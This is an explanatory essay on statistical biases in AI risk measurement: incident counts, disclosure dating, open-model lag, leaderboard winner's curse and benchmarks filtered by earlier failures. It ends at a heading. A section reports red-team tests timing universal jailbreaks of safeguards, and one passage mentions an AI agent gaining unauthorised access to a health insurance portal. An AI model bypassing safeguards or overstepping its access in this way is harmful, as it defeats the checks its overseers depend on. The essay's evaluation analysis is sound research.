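Stanford HAI's annual survey of the field, *AI Index Report 2026*, takes its main incident count from the AI Incident Database, an open collection of cases in which AI systems caused or nearly caused harm. The count stayed below 100 a year until 2022, then reached 233 in 2024 and 362 in 2025, a 55% rise from 2024. If the share of incidents detected had grown from 20% to 31% in that year, the count would have risen by the same amount with no change in the true number of incidents.

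Human editors decide which submissions enter the database. Stanford HAI says that this improves the records but slows additions, and that coverage is biased towards English-language media and highly visible incidents. A constant bias would barely distort a comparison between two years, since it would lower both counts in the same proportion. A change in coverage would distort it more, for instance if more newspapers assigned reporters to AI.

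The OECD, an intergovernmental organisation, runs a monitor that automatically collects incidents from news in many languages. Its monthly count peaked at 435 in January 2026. Stanford HAI points out that both sources show a sharp increase. Their agreement is weaker evidence of a real increase than it seems, because both rely heavily on the press, and a surge of media interest would raise both counts.

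In a survey of businesses by the AI Index and McKinsey, a consulting firm, the share of organizations reporting any AI incident was 8% in both 2024 and 2025, but among those that reported incidents, the share with three to five rose from 30% to 50%. These answers depend on what the companies noticed rather than what newspapers reported, and they probably miss many of the cases in the public databases, such as fraudsters using deepfakes to impersonate an actor.

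The definition of an incident can also change. The AI Incident Database keeps adding to the rules it uses to accept or reject reports, because "AI" and the harms it indirectly causes have no clear boundaries. *Indexing AI Risks with Incidents, Issues, and Variants* (McGregor, Paeth and Lam, 2022) describes a backlog of submissions that did not meet the criteria. A looser rule could immediately turn such a backlog into incidents. *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2025) reviews more than 750 incidents and concludes that some uncertainty about cause, severity and technical details is unavoidable.

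The MIT AI Risk Repository, which classifies the same reports, states that some sampling bias is inevitable because reporting is voluntary. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes the database's statistics as heavily affected by sampling bias and instead compares similar incidents that did and did not lead to a response. This is a sensible use of the records because comparing documented cases does not require an accurate total.

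Even a perfect count of incidents would have to be divided by the amount of use to measure risk. The AI Incident Database cites aviation, where deaths per passenger mile have fallen 81-fold since 1970. If people use AI systems three times as much and incidents double, the risk per use has fallen by a third. The count of 362 incidents has no comparable measure of use to go with it.

### Estimating what nobody reported

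The simplest correction is to search the same outlets and languages every year, with the same search terms and the same number of editors' hours. An analyst can approximate this afterwards by counting only the incidents that a fixed set of newspapers covered, although those newspapers may have become more attentive to AI incidents. A company with access to its own logs can do better by using the same procedure each year to examine a random sample of, say, 10,000 sessions.

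It can also measure its detection rate by planting incidents. If security staff stage 50 harmless imitation breaches and the monitoring system catches 15, the detection rate is 30%, so 18 detected real incidents imply a total of about 18 / 0.3 = 60. In the example above, the same exercise in the first year would have given an estimate of 10 / 0.1 = 100, showing that real incidents fell even though detections rose. The staged breaches have to be about as hard to notice as the real ones, which is difficult to arrange for failures that nobody has yet imagined.

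Statisticians can estimate how many incidents public databases miss by using a method from ecology, which estimates the size of an animal population from the overlap between two catches. Suppose one database lists 100 incidents, another lists 80, and 40 appear in both. The first lists half of the incidents in the second, so if the two were compiled independently, it probably lists half of all incidents, and the total is about 200. Together they list 140, so about 60 are missing from both. If both databases draw on the same newspapers, they overlap more than independent ones would, and the estimated total is too small.

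### Three dates for one incident

An OpenAI agent gained access to a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, in June 2026. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the Australian government received a report in September. The incident can therefore be dated by occurrence, discovery or disclosure. If OpenAI had introduced a new safeguard in July, a chart by disclosure date would have made it look less effective by placing the incident after it, although the access happened before. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed breaches dating back to April, which the same kind of chart would count in July.

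To judge an intervention, an analyst should date each incident by when it occurred. Counts for the most recent months will then be too low, because companies have not yet disclosed all the incidents. Suppose 20 incidents happen every month, and companies disclose five of them in the same month and five in each of the next three. At the end of September, a chart by date of occurrence shows 20 incidents for June, 15 for July, 10 for August and 5 for September. A safeguard introduced in July would seem to have cut monthly incidents by three quarters even if it had no effect. The analyst can avoid this error by giving companies the same time to disclose each month's incidents, for example by counting only those disclosed in the month they happened or the month after. The count is then 10 for each month from June to August, and the September count is not available until the end of October.

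The same problem affects annual totals. The AI Incident Database keeps adding incidents to past years, according to Our World in Data's *Global annual number of reported artificial intelligence incidents and controversies* (2025). A fair comparison of 2024 and 2025 would use each year's count as it stood early in the following year.

Discovery dates also distort measures of how fast a company responds. Suppose an intruder gets in on 1 June and the company closes the gap on 1 September. If the company discovers the breach on 1 August, it appears to have responded in one month. If better monitoring lets it discover the breach on 1 July, it appears to have taken two months. This is analogous to lead time in screening, except that here the extra time makes the better system look worse.

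### How far open models lag behind closed ones

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, lag behind closed models, which are available only through their developers' services. Governments care about this lag because dangerous capabilities may become available without safeguards once open models catch up. Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in May 2026 that the lag averaged four months. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, it found the most recent date on which the best closed model was not significantly better than the best open model available that day, using an index that combines many benchmarks. When it required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the estimate rose to six months.

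Both figures run from release dates, but a developer may finish a model long before releasing it. The two ways of measuring are related as follows:

lag by completion = lag by release + closed model's wait − open model's wait

where each wait is the time between completion and release. Suppose a company finishes a closed model in January and releases it in May, and another finishes an equally good open model in August and releases it in September. The lag is four months by release and seven by completion. If closed developers start spending longer on safety tests before release, open models will seem to be catching up even if they are progressing no faster.

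The difference can be as large as the lag itself. Epoch AI's table gives OpenAI's o3 model a publication date of 20 December 2024 and a release date of 16 April 2025, almost four months apart. Neither is the date OpenAI finished training it, which outsiders seldom know. Epoch AI also warns that its estimate may be too small because companies do not always release their most capable models. Epoch AI does not call any of this lead-time bias, and the term is again only an analogy.

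Which date to use depends on the purpose. Someone who wants to know how quickly open developers can reproduce a capability needs completion dates. A hospital or bank that uses closed models to prepare its defences needs the date it got access. "Release" can be ambiguous here. For example, Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5 in June 2026 to a small number of partners, who could start preparing before anyone else.

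The measured lag between open and closed models also depends on the test. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (2026), by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, compared their cyber skills. The open model GLM-5.2, from June 2026, matched a closed model from February 2026 on short tasks, but on long simulated attacks it matched one from November 2025. AISI put the lag at four to seven months, down from six to ten for open models released between January and September 2025. It used a fixed set of 70 short tasks so that it could compare new results with old ones, but the measured lag could still change if developers changed how long they wait before release.

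Epoch AI's broader index had moved slightly the other way, from an average lag of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 to four months in 2026. By October 2026, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put the lag on cyber skills at six to seven months. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two compared with private ones. However, some of the private results may exaggerate the gap, because outside companies that host open models sometimes run them badly.

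### When a capability first appears

According to AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025), AISI first saw a model outperform human experts at troubleshooting laboratory experiments in mid-2024, and first tested a model that could complete any expert-level cyber task in 2025. Each capability had appeared by that date at the latest, but it may have existed earlier in a model that AISI had not tested, or had tested too lightly.

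The date on which a capability is first detected depends partly on how many attempts the tester gives each model. Suppose three successive models complete a difficult task in 2%, 5% and 20% of attempts. With five attempts each, the chances of seeing at least one success are about 10%, 23% and 67%, so the tester is most likely to date the capability to the third model. With 50 attempts each, the chances for the same models are about 64%, 92% and almost 100%, so the tester will probably date it to the first.

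Better instructions and tools have a similar effect. AISI spent two weeks improving those it gave to one leading model, and the model's success rate on a set of cyber tasks rose by nearly 10 percentage points. The improved set-up also reached a 25% success rate with about 13% of the token budget. If a capability had first appeared after this work, a chart of first sightings would have dated it to the day of the new test, even though the model itself had not changed.

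This closely parallels cancer screening, although AISI does not make the comparison. Suppose a capability exists from January and criminals first use it in December. Ordinary tests would reveal it in June, and more thorough ones in March. If a government introduces the thorough tests together with a new safeguard, the time from detection to first misuse grows from six months to nine. The misuse still happens in December, so the extra three months come from earlier detection and are not evidence that the safeguard worked, though an official might credit it with the delay. The earlier warning may still be valuable.

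Testers can correct the date by retesting old models with current methods, using the same number of attempts for each, and moving the date back if an older model succeeds. Where this isn't possible, they can report an interval from the last model that failed an adequate test to the first that passed. Closed models are harder to retest than open ones because the developer can change or withdraw them.

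### How long a safeguard holds

AISI also measures how long its experts need to find a *universal jailbreak*, a way around a model's safeguards that works for a wide range of forbidden requests. It tested two systems released six months apart on requests related to biological misuse. The earlier one took 10 minutes to break and the later one over seven hours. The UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet* presented this as a "roughly 40-fold improvement" between model generations.

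That is a bold description of two tests on two systems. Biological misuse is one of the most heavily defended areas, and AISI found much less progress in other areas and on some other systems. AISI had also broken every system it had tested by then. Still, a gap this large is unlikely to be due to chance alone, and AISI reports that several companies had added further layers of protection.

The two times also have different starting points. The experts broke the first system with a weakness that was already public, so the 10 minutes leave out the time someone else spent finding it. No public weakness was enough to break the second system, so the seven hours include finding a new one. If the original discovery had taken, say, five hours, the first system would have taken more than five hours to break in total, and the second would have taken less than twice as long. The 10 minutes are still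 the relevant figure for a criminal who can use what others have published.

The result also depends on who attacks the system. AISI expects that a novice would have needed far longer than its experts to break the second system. Experts also improve with practice, which would make later safeguards look weaker than they are. A fair comparison would use people of similar experience, give them the same tools and hours, and vary which system they attack first.

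Someone also has to decide what counts as a break. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and within three days the US government knew of a report of a way around its safeguards. In Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company classified this as minor and said that nobody had found a universal jailbreak by 30 June, although experts were still trying. The same safeguard therefore lasted less than three days by one definition and at least three weeks by the other. (AISI's strict definition asks for answers nearly as accurate as those of a similar model without safeguards. A time to break is in any case a different measure from an attack success rate.)

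A safeguard that nobody has broken has no recorded time to break, so an analyst may leave it out. Suppose ten testers all break an old safeguard, taking five hours on average. Ten equally skilled testers then spend up to ten hours each on a new one. Two succeed, after two and four hours, and the other eight run out of time. The successful attempts average three hours, which makes the new safeguard look weaker than the old one. Counting each failure as ten hours raises the average to 8.6 hours, which is still too low because those eight testers would have needed more than ten hours to succeed.

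Survival analysis, which medical researchers use when some patients are still alive at the end of a study, records the unfinished attempts as "more than 10 hours". If the chance of a break is the same in every hour, the estimated average time to a break is the total time spent divided by the number of breaks. This gives 50 / 10 = 5 hours for the old safeguard and 86 / 2 = 43 hours for the new one. The second figure depends heavily on the assumption of a constant chance, since nobody tried for longer than 10 hours. It is more cautious to say that 80% of testers had not broken the new safeguard after 10 hours.

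When testers trying to bypass a safeguard stop at different times, the analyst can estimate the percentage still unsuccessful step by step. Suppose one of ten testers succeeds at two hours, leaving 90% unsuccessful. Three testers then give up, and one of the remaining six succeeds at four hours. The estimated share still unsuccessful is 90% × 5/6 = 75%. This assumes that the testers who gave up had the same chance of succeeding later as those who continued. If they gave up because they were making no progress, the estimate makes the safeguard look weaker than it is, so testers should agree on a stopping time before they begin.

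## Reporting the best of many models

Before releasing a model, a developer often trains several versions with different data, settings or random starting points, runs them all on the same test, and publishes the best score. That score tends to be too high, even if the test is sound and the developer reports the result accurately. Every score reflects some luck as well as ability, and picking the highest favours the lucky versions. Suppose a company trains 27 versions with a worthless new method and compares the best of them with its one old model. If all 28 models are equally good, the old one has only a 1 in 28 chance of scoring highest, so the new method will nearly always seem to work.

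### Why the best score is too high

Suppose two versions of a model would each solve 79% of all possible tasks of some kind. On any particular test, each scores either 81% or 77%, with equal probability. If their scores are independent, at least one of them scores 81% in three cases out of four, so the best score averages 80%, one point above their true ability. If they always get the same score, the best score is 81% half the time and 77% the other half, so it averages 79% and is not inflated.

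The general case works the same way. Let σ be the typical size (standard deviation) of the error in one score, and let ρ be the correlation between the errors of any two versions. If *k* versions are equally good and their errors follow a normal distribution, the score of version *i* is

score = ability + σ√ρ × *Z* + σ√(1 − ρ) × *εᵢ*

*Z* is luck that all the versions share, for instance because the test happens to contain tasks that suit them all. Each *εᵢ* is one version's own luck, and all these quantities are independent standard normal draws. The choice of version cannot affect *Z*, which averages zero. It picks out the largest *ε*, so

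expected inflation = σ√(1 − ρ) × expected maximum of *k* standard normal draws

The expected maximum is 0.56 for two draws, 1.54 for ten, 2.00 for 27 and 2.51 for 100. On a test of 500 pass-or-fail tasks, a model with an ability of 79% has an error of σ = √(0.79 × 0.21 / 500), or about 1.8 percentage points. The expected inflation of the best score, in points, is then:

| Versions tried | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.5 | ρ = 0.9 |
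|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | 0.7 | 0.3 |
| 10 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 0.9 |
| 27 | 3.6 | 2.6 | 1.2 |
| 100 | 4.6 | 3.2 | 1.4 |

The first few extra versions add most of the upward bias, and closely related versions add much less than independent ones. A test with four times as many tasks would halve every figure in the table.

Real versions also differ in ability, so part of the winner's lead is genuine. Suppose the true abilities of 27 versions vary by 1.8 points, as much as their errors do, and the errors are independent. The best score will be about 5.1 points above the average ability. Half of that lead is luck, so the published score is about 2.6 points too high, but the chosen version is still about 2.6 points better than average.

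### Private testing on Chatbot Arena

Visitors to the website Chatbot Arena type a request, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, a method of estimating skill from pairwise contests. A model rated 100 points above another wins about 64% of the contests between them.

Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) report in *The Leaderboard Illusion* that Meta privately tested 27 versions on the site in the month before it released its Llama 4 models, and another 16 on the site's leaderboard for models that handle images. Google tested ten between January and March 2025. Developers did not have to publish the scores of versions they dropped. The researchers found no private tests by academic groups and concluded that only some developers knew about the option. Several of the researchers disclose that they work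 for Cohere, whose models compete on the site.

The site's operator, LMArena, disputed much of this in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup*. It said that its policy on unreleased models had been public since March 2024, that any developer could test as many versions as capacity allowed, and that it had helped Cohere test nine.

The two sides also disagree about the size of the inflation. Singh and colleagues simulated developers who test many versions and keep the best, but they report the gain inconsistently, as about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 in another. LMArena objected that the result depended on how much the simulated versions varied, and that the researchers had chosen this amount arbitrarily. Its technical note, *Feedback on Figure 7*, adds that the simulation mixes luck with real differences between versions, and that helping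 developers find their best model is part of a benchmark's job. In LMArena's own simulation, the best of 50 identical models gained about 11 points after 3,000 votes.

That figure is believable. With 3,000 votes between evenly matched models, the standard error of a rating is about 6 points. The highest of 50 independent draws is on average 2.25 standard errors too high, or about 14 points.

Such a gain is small as a difference in quality, but it can move a model several places in the ranking. Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model without telling the operator. The copies received ratings of 1,052 and 1,069, and four other models ranked between them. LMArena replied that the error margins overlapped, so the gap was within the expected noise. The reply is correct, since with margins of about ±21 points two identical models would differ by 12 points on average.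 But it doesn't answer the objection, because the winner's curse consists of such chance differences, and a developer who could hide the lower rating would have gained from this one.

The inflation does fade as new visitors vote, as LMArena also argues, but it fades slowly if the rating pools old and new votes. A model that gained an undeserved 11 points from its first 3,000 votes would still be 6.6 points too high after 2,000 more. LMArena promised that if a developer had tested more than ten versions in parallel, it would mark the model's rating as provisional until the model had received 2,000 new votes. Discarding the votes from before the release would remove the inflation at once.

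The argument that private testing helps developers find good models also assumes that users get the winning version. According to Singh and colleagues, the site did not guarantee that the public could use the listed version. They recommend publishing every score, including those of private versions, and limiting each developer to perhaps three versions at a time.

### Estimating the luck at the top of a leaderboard

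The winner's curse can also affect public leaderboards, even without private testing. A leaderboard ranks many noisy scores, so the model in first place has probably been lucky. *SOTA or Luck?* (Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues, 2026) estimates how much this luck inflates the top score, using a table of which model solved which task. Its main example is SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of 500 programming tasks from 12 software projects. In early 2026 the benchmark's leaderboard had 173 entries, each a model with its harness, and two of them tied for first place with 79.2%.

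The method is a form of *bootstrap*, which treats the available tasks as a stand-in for all possible tasks and draws new samples from them. Each round draws 268 of the 500 tasks at random, with repeats allowed, and ranks all the entries on that sample. Using the same sample for every entry preserves the correlation between their scores. The top entry in a sample usually scores higher there than on the full 500 tasks, and the difference is a measure of the luck that put it first.

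Xu and colleagues average this difference over 5,000 rounds, then multiply it by √(268/500), or 0.73, because scores on 268 tasks are noisier than scores on 500. An average difference of about 1.23 points becomes an adjustment of 0.90 points, which lowers the leaders' score from 79.2% to 78.3%. The same procedure gives an adjustment for second place, third place and so on, so each adjustment applies to a position on the leaderboard rather than to a particular model.

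Each sample has fewer than 500 tasks because some gaps in the original scores are due to chance. Full-size samples would treat these gaps too much like real differences, so the same entries would win too often and the method would underestimate the effect of luck. Smaller samples add enough random variation to outweigh the chance gaps, but samples that are too small also obscure real differences.

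### Rank intervals and tiers

The same rounds show how stable each entry's rank is. On SWE-bench Verified, the two leaders came first in 30.5% and 29.0% of rounds, and the third-place entry came first in 26.4%. Xu and colleagues also report a *rank interval* for each entry, which is the range of ranks left after cutting off up to 10% of the rounds at either end. It runs from 1 to 6 for both leaders, from 1 to 7 for the third-place entry, and from 5 to 21 for the two entries tied for ninth.

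They then group entries into tiers, starting at the top of the list and adding entries to a tier as long as all its intervals share at least one rank. Intervals of 1 to 6, 1 to 7 and 2 to 13 share ranks 2 to 6, so those three entries belong together, while an entry with an interval of 8 to 20 would start a new tier. The top tier of SWE-bench Verified has 13entries, whose intervals all include rank 6. The test cannot determine the order of entries within a tier, though they may still differ in ability. The size of a tier also depends on the interval level the analyst chooses. With 95% intervals instead of 80%, the top tier grows from 13 entries to 24.

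As a rough comparison, the formula for the best of *k* versions gives an inflation of 0.9 points for thirteen equally good entries if their errors have a correlation of about 0.91. That correlation is plausible for entries that attempt the same tasks and often use the same underlying model, though the entries are unlikely to be exactly equal in quality.

The record on SWE-bench Verified rose 13 times in 2025, by a median of 0.8 points, and seven of the 13 gains were smaller than the estimated inflation of 0.9 points. Xu and colleagues advise developers to claim a new record only when their lead exceeds the estimated inflation. This is a sensible rule of thumb, but it does not show that the seven gains were luck. The previous record was also the best of many scores, so it was inflated too, and much of the inflation cancels when one record is subtracted from the next. The 0.9-point estimate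 also comes from the 2026 leaderboard, and the inflation may have been different when there were fewer entries.

The adjustment for first place is larger on small tests. Across 14 benchmarks, it ranged from 0.09 to 3.86 points and exceeded one point on seven of them. It was largest for the instruction-following part of LiveBench, which has only 50 tasks and placed 19 of 81 models in the top tier. The top tier contained more than one model on 12 of the 14 benchmarks.

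### How well the adjustment works

Xu and colleagues checked the method by splitting each benchmark's tasks in half at random, 200 times. They ranked the models and computed the adjustment on one half, then scored the models on the other half. The top-ranked model's score was off by an average of 2.38 points across the benchmarks before the adjustment and 0.73 points after. These errors are larger than they would be on a full leaderboard because each half has fewer tasks.

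They also simulated 100 leaderboards resembling SWE-bench Verified, in which they knew every model's true ability. The winner's score was 1.41 points too high on average, and the adjustment reduced this to 0.21. The typical error of a single winner's score (the root mean square) fell much less, from 1.97 points to 1.55, because the adjustment doesn't remove the ordinary uncertainty of a 500-task test.

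The method can also overcorrect. In one simulation, two models had true abilities of 50% and 60% on a 500-task test. The better model won almost every time, so the real inflation was less than 0.01 points, but the method subtracted 0.18. When the abilities were 50% and 50.5%, the worse model won 43% of the time, and the method reduced the inflation from 1.23 points to 0.22. The method therefore works best when the models have similar abilities, which is also when a correction matters most.

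The method assumes that the tasks are independent draws from one large population and that the set of models is fixed. The proof also assumes groups of exactly equal models with clear gaps between the groups, which Xu and colleagues call a simplification. Independence is doubtful for SWE-bench Verified because tasks from the same software project resemble each other. But in a separate check, the adjustment was 1.12 points when Xu and colleagues resampled individual tasks and 1.16 when they let tasks from the same project vary together. These two figures are closer to each other than either is to the main estimate of 0.90.

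### How many hidden versions could a claim survive?

A leaderboard's data can reveal the luck involved in choosing among the listed models, but it contains nothing about versions that a developer tested privately and dropped. In *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, Yang and Chen (2026) therefore calculate how many versions a developer could have tried before its lead over a rival stopped being good evidence, rather than guess how many it did try.

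The analyst first divides the lead by its standard error to get a ratio called *z*. For a single version chosen in advance, a *z* above 1.64 counts as evidence at the usual 5% level. The analyst then assumes the worst case, in which every hidden version is exactly as good as the rival and the whole lead is luck. Under that assumption, the analyst calculates the chance that the best of *k* versions would lead by at least as much as the published model, and finds the largest *k* that keeps this chance below 5%.

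A single version with no real advantage would achieve a lead with a *z* of at least 2.61 only 0.45% of the time. If the attempts were independent, the best of 11 such versions would achieve it 4.9% of the time, and the best of 27 would achieve it 11.5% of the time. A claim based on this lead would therefore hold with 11 hidden versions but not with 27. Correlated versions vary less independently, so the claim could hold with more of them. Repeating the calculation for each possible correlation produces a *sensitivity curve*, which might show, for example, that a claim holds with up to 17 hidden versions if every pair has a correlation of at least 0.56.

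Yang and Chen applied this to the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open-weight models by their average score on six benchmarks. They compared each of 394 models with the one directly below it. In 391 cases the lead was too small to count as evidence, even if the developer had tested only one version. The median *z* was 0.17. A claim to have overtaken the next model on the list was therefore almost never supported, with or without hidden testing. This is partly because neighbours in a list of 395 models are bound to be close, and the first model may still be better than the hundredth.

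Hidden versions matter for the few larger leads. The top model's lead had a *z* of 2.61, the value used above. With 27 hidden versions, the number Meta tested on Chatbot Arena, the claim held only if every pair of versions had a correlation of at least 0.69. After Yang and Chen allowed for uncertainty in the other inputs, the required correlation rose to 0.85. On a newer edition of the leaderboard, one lead with a *z* of 3.01 passed every variant of the test. Yang and Chen do not accuse any developer of private testing, and 27 is only a reference number from a different site.

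### Which correlation to use

Because the result depends heavily on ρ, Yang and Chen measured it in groups of related models. They trained five versions of a small open model and scored each by its average on two benchmarks, MMLU (14,042 questions on many subjects) and GSM8K (1,319 maths problems). When they pooled all the questions, the versions' results had a correlation of about 0.90, but the correlation between errors in the average score was only 0.46.

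The difference arises because the average gives both benchmarks equal weight, while the smaller one, GSM8K, contributes most of the chance variation. GSM8K accounted for 91% of the variance in the average score, and the correlation between versions on its problems was just 0.40. The pooled correlation mostly reflects MMLU, where the correlation was 0.94. If σ stays the same, a developer who used 0.90 in the formula instead of 0.46 would multiply by 0.32 instead of 0.73 and underestimate the inflation by more than half.

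The correlation of 0.46 assumes that a new test would have new questions from the same subjects. When Yang and Chen resampled whole MMLU subjects instead, the correlation rose to 0.92. The size of the error changes too, so σ and ρ must come from the same kind of resampling. The correlation also depends on the training method. It was 0.81 in a group of models trained with a technique that changes the model less. Outsiders cannot measure the correlation among versions that a company never released, so the method produces a curve instead of a single corrected score.

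A leaderboard could avoid much of this guesswork by asking developers to report how many versions they tested and to prove that they had fixed the list before seeing any results. Alternatively, a developer can choose the best version on one set of tasks and report its score on another. This removes the winner's curse without any assumption about *k* or ρ, but it makes the reported score less precise. Splitting 500 tasks in half, for example, raises the error in the score from 1.8 points to 2.6.

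### Tuning repeatedly on the same test

A second set of tasks protects the score only as long as nobody uses the results to improve the model. Developers who test a model, adjust it and test it again use each result to design the next version, rather than just choosing from a fixed list. The sensitivity curve does not cover this case, which can inflate the score much more than the formula for the best of *k* suggests.

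Suppose a contestant who knows nothing about the subject takes a test of 500 yes-or-no questions with secret answers, and can submit as many answer sheets as he likes. He fills in 100 sheets at random. The best one will score about 56%, as the formula predicts. But he can use the scores to build a new sheet. He reverses every answer on the sheets that scored below 50%, so that all 100 are slightly better than chance, and then takes the majority answer to each question. The new sheet will score about 64%, though he would still score about 50% on new questions.

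Blum and Hardt (2015) designed a scheme called the Ladder to limit this in machine learning competitions. The Ladder reveals a new score only if that score beats the contestant's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. With a large enough margin, the contestant in the example would learn almost nothing from most of his 100 sheets. The scheme needs an organiser who keeps the answers secret, so it can't help with a benchmark that developers download and run themselves.

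Software now does much of this tuning. It generates many possible instructions for a model, tries them on sample questions and refines the best. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Yang Xu, Jiefu Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to report the results. When the search ends, the developer freezes a shortlist of instructions and takes a new pool of questions. The developer then splits this pool in half ten times, each time using one half to decide how much weight each instruction gets and the other half to compute the scores. The reported result is the average over the ten splits, with a bootstrap to estimate its uncertainty.

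Xu, Zhang and colleagues tested this with 11 open-weight models on maths and law questions. On maths, with instructions from a random search, the best instruction's score was on average 3.06 points above their reference value, while their own method's estimate was within 0.01 points of it. In 44 comparisons of tuned instructions with the default ones, the best score correctly showed which was better 21 times, and their method did so 42 times.

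These results exaggerate the problem, because the reference value is the performance of a weighted mixture of all the shortlisted instructions. The weights are nearly equal, so an instruction that scores 35% gets just 51% of the weight when its only competitor scores 30%. The best instruction may beat such a mixture because it really is better. When Xu, Zhang and colleagues compared each method's estimate with its own target, measured on new questions, the average errors were almost the same, at 0.22 points for the best score and 0.24 for their method. Both methods got the direction right in 165 of 176 cases.

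Repeated tuning can still inflate scores despite the near-tie. Both methods used questions that had played no part in the search, so the comparison excludes any gains from luck during tuning. A developer who reports the score from the tuning questions would include those gains in full. The experiment suggests that most of the improvement in accuracy comes from using new questions for the final choice, and that the more elaborate weighting adds little. Xu, Zhang and colleagues leave open-ended searches, in which developers keep generating new candidates, to future work.

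### Errors that resampling cannot find

The bootstrap detects luck by measuring how much scores change when the tasks are resampled, so it can't distinguish ability from an error that affects every sample in the same way. Suppose a model saw the answers to 50 of a benchmark's 500 tasks during training, a form of contamination. It will have seen about a tenth of the tasks in every sample, so its advantage will appear each time and the adjustment won't remove it. The adjustment also won't remove the effect of flawed tasks that reject correct answers.

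The adjustment that Xu and colleagues propose also treats each model's recorded answers as fixed. Many models answer differently when they are run again, so a developer who runs the same model ten times and submits the best run benefits from luck. Resampling the tasks will not fully reveal that luck, and measuring it requires repeated runs.

Developers can choose among benchmarks as well as among versions. Suppose a new training method has no effect, and a company compares the new model with the old one on 20 independent benchmarks. The new model will score higher on about ten by chance. If the company publishes only those ten, readers will see ten improvements out of ten, even if each score is accurate and each model had a single attempt. No analysis of the published scores can recover the missing ones. Readers would need a list of the benchmarks the company committed to before testing.

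## Tests built from earlier failures

To build a difficult test with little effort, developers often collect tasks that an existing model has failed. Most language models answer with some randomness, so some of those failures were bad luck, and the same model will pass part of the test on a second attempt. This is regression to the mean, and it is the reverse of the winner's curse, because selecting a model's failures makes it look worse than it is.

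### How an unchanged model improves

Suppose a model gives a forbidden answer with probability 0.9 to each of 500 prompts and with probability 0.1 to each of another 500. In one run, it fails about 450 of the first group and 50 of the second. The developer keeps the 500 prompts the model failed as a test, so the starting failure rate on that test is 100%. When the same model takes the test again, it fails about 405 of the 450 and 5 of the 50, or 82%. A useless safeguard added between the two runs would appear to cut the failure rate by 18 points.

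In the second run, the model fails about 90 of the 500 prompts that the developer threw away, all of which it passed in the first run. These new failures offset the missing ones, so the total over all 1,000 prompts is still 500.

In general, if *m* is the average probability of failure across all the prompts and *v* is the variance of that probability from prompt to prompt,

expected failure rate on the second run = *m* + *v* / *m*

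In the example, the repeat failure rate is 0.5 + 0.16 / 0.5 = 0.82. A model that always fails the same prompts shows no regression to the mean. The effect is greatest when failures are rare and could happen on any prompt. If a model has a 1% chance of failing each of 100,000 prompts, the developer will collect about 1,000 failures, and the unchanged model will repeat only about 10 of them.

### Benchmarks that existing models had to fail

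*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a benchmark of 2,500 difficult academic questions. Before submitting a question, contributors had to try it on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1, and also on o1-mini and o1-preview if it had no image. If the question required a short written answer, every model had to get it wrong. If it was multiple-choice, at most one model could answer correctly. The organisers logged over 70,000 attempts, and about 13,000 questions went on to human reviewers.

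On the finished benchmark, GPT-4o scored 2.7%, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1%, Gemini 1.5 Pro 4.6% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues say that the low scores are partly by design. They attribute the points the models did get to randomness and lucky guesses, and warn that small changes near zero are weak evidence of progress. The exception for multiple-choice questions may also have added to the scores. Such questions make up 24% of the benchmark. Had each been answered correctly by one of the four models during screening, the four would average 6% without any further lucky guesses, compared with their actual average of 4.9%.

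The screened models would be at a disadvantage even if each gave the same answer every time it was asked a question. Suppose an old and a new model each answer 500 of 1,000 submitted questions correctly, and 450 of these are the same questions. The organisers keep only the 500 that the old model got wrong. The old model now scores 0%, while the new one scores 10% because it can answer 50 of the remaining questions, although the two are equally good. A later jump to 50% would be harder to explain by this filtering, because two equally good models would need to answer almost unrelated sets of questions correctly.

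The published scores don't show how large this disadvantage was. On the text-only questions, o3-mini, which wasn't used in the screening, scored 13.4% and o1, which was, scored 7.8%. But o3-mini was far ahead in maths (18.6% against 7.4%) and behind in the humanities (5.2% against 8.8%), which looks more like a difference in skills than a general disadvantage for o1. Grok 2, which also wasn't used in the screening, scored 3.0% on the full benchmark, less than o1, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro, all of which were used. Scores for all the models on the questions before screening would show how large the disadvantage was.

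*Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) is older but provides more direct evidence. The researchers used 18 language models in turn to filter four existing tests. For each model, they trained many simple classifiers on its internal representation of the questions and discarded the questions that most of the classifiers got right. On one test of whether a sentence follows from another, most models scored between 80% and 90% before filtering. After filtering with the strongest model, none scored above 45%, compared with about 33% for guessing. The ranking of the models changed with the choice of filter, and a model did much worse when it and the filter came from the same pretrained model.

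The filters also favoured questions on which human annotators had disagreed. This is another problem with selecting questions by failure, because a model also "fails" when the official answer is wrong. Suppose 200 of 10,000 questions have a wrong official answer, and a model gets 95% of the other 9,800 right. It fails 490 of those and all 200 faulty ones, so faulty questions rise from 2% of the original test to 29% of the filtered one. A perfect model could then score at most 71%.

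Human review can remove many such questions, but probably not all. Phan and colleagues estimate that experts disagree with the official answer to 15.4% of the public questions in Humanity's Last Exam, even after two rounds of audits. They attribute this to the difficulty of the material and point to similar rates in other expert-level benchmarks. Their explanation is fair, but selecting questions that models had failed would also have raised the rate.

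### The ImageNet replication

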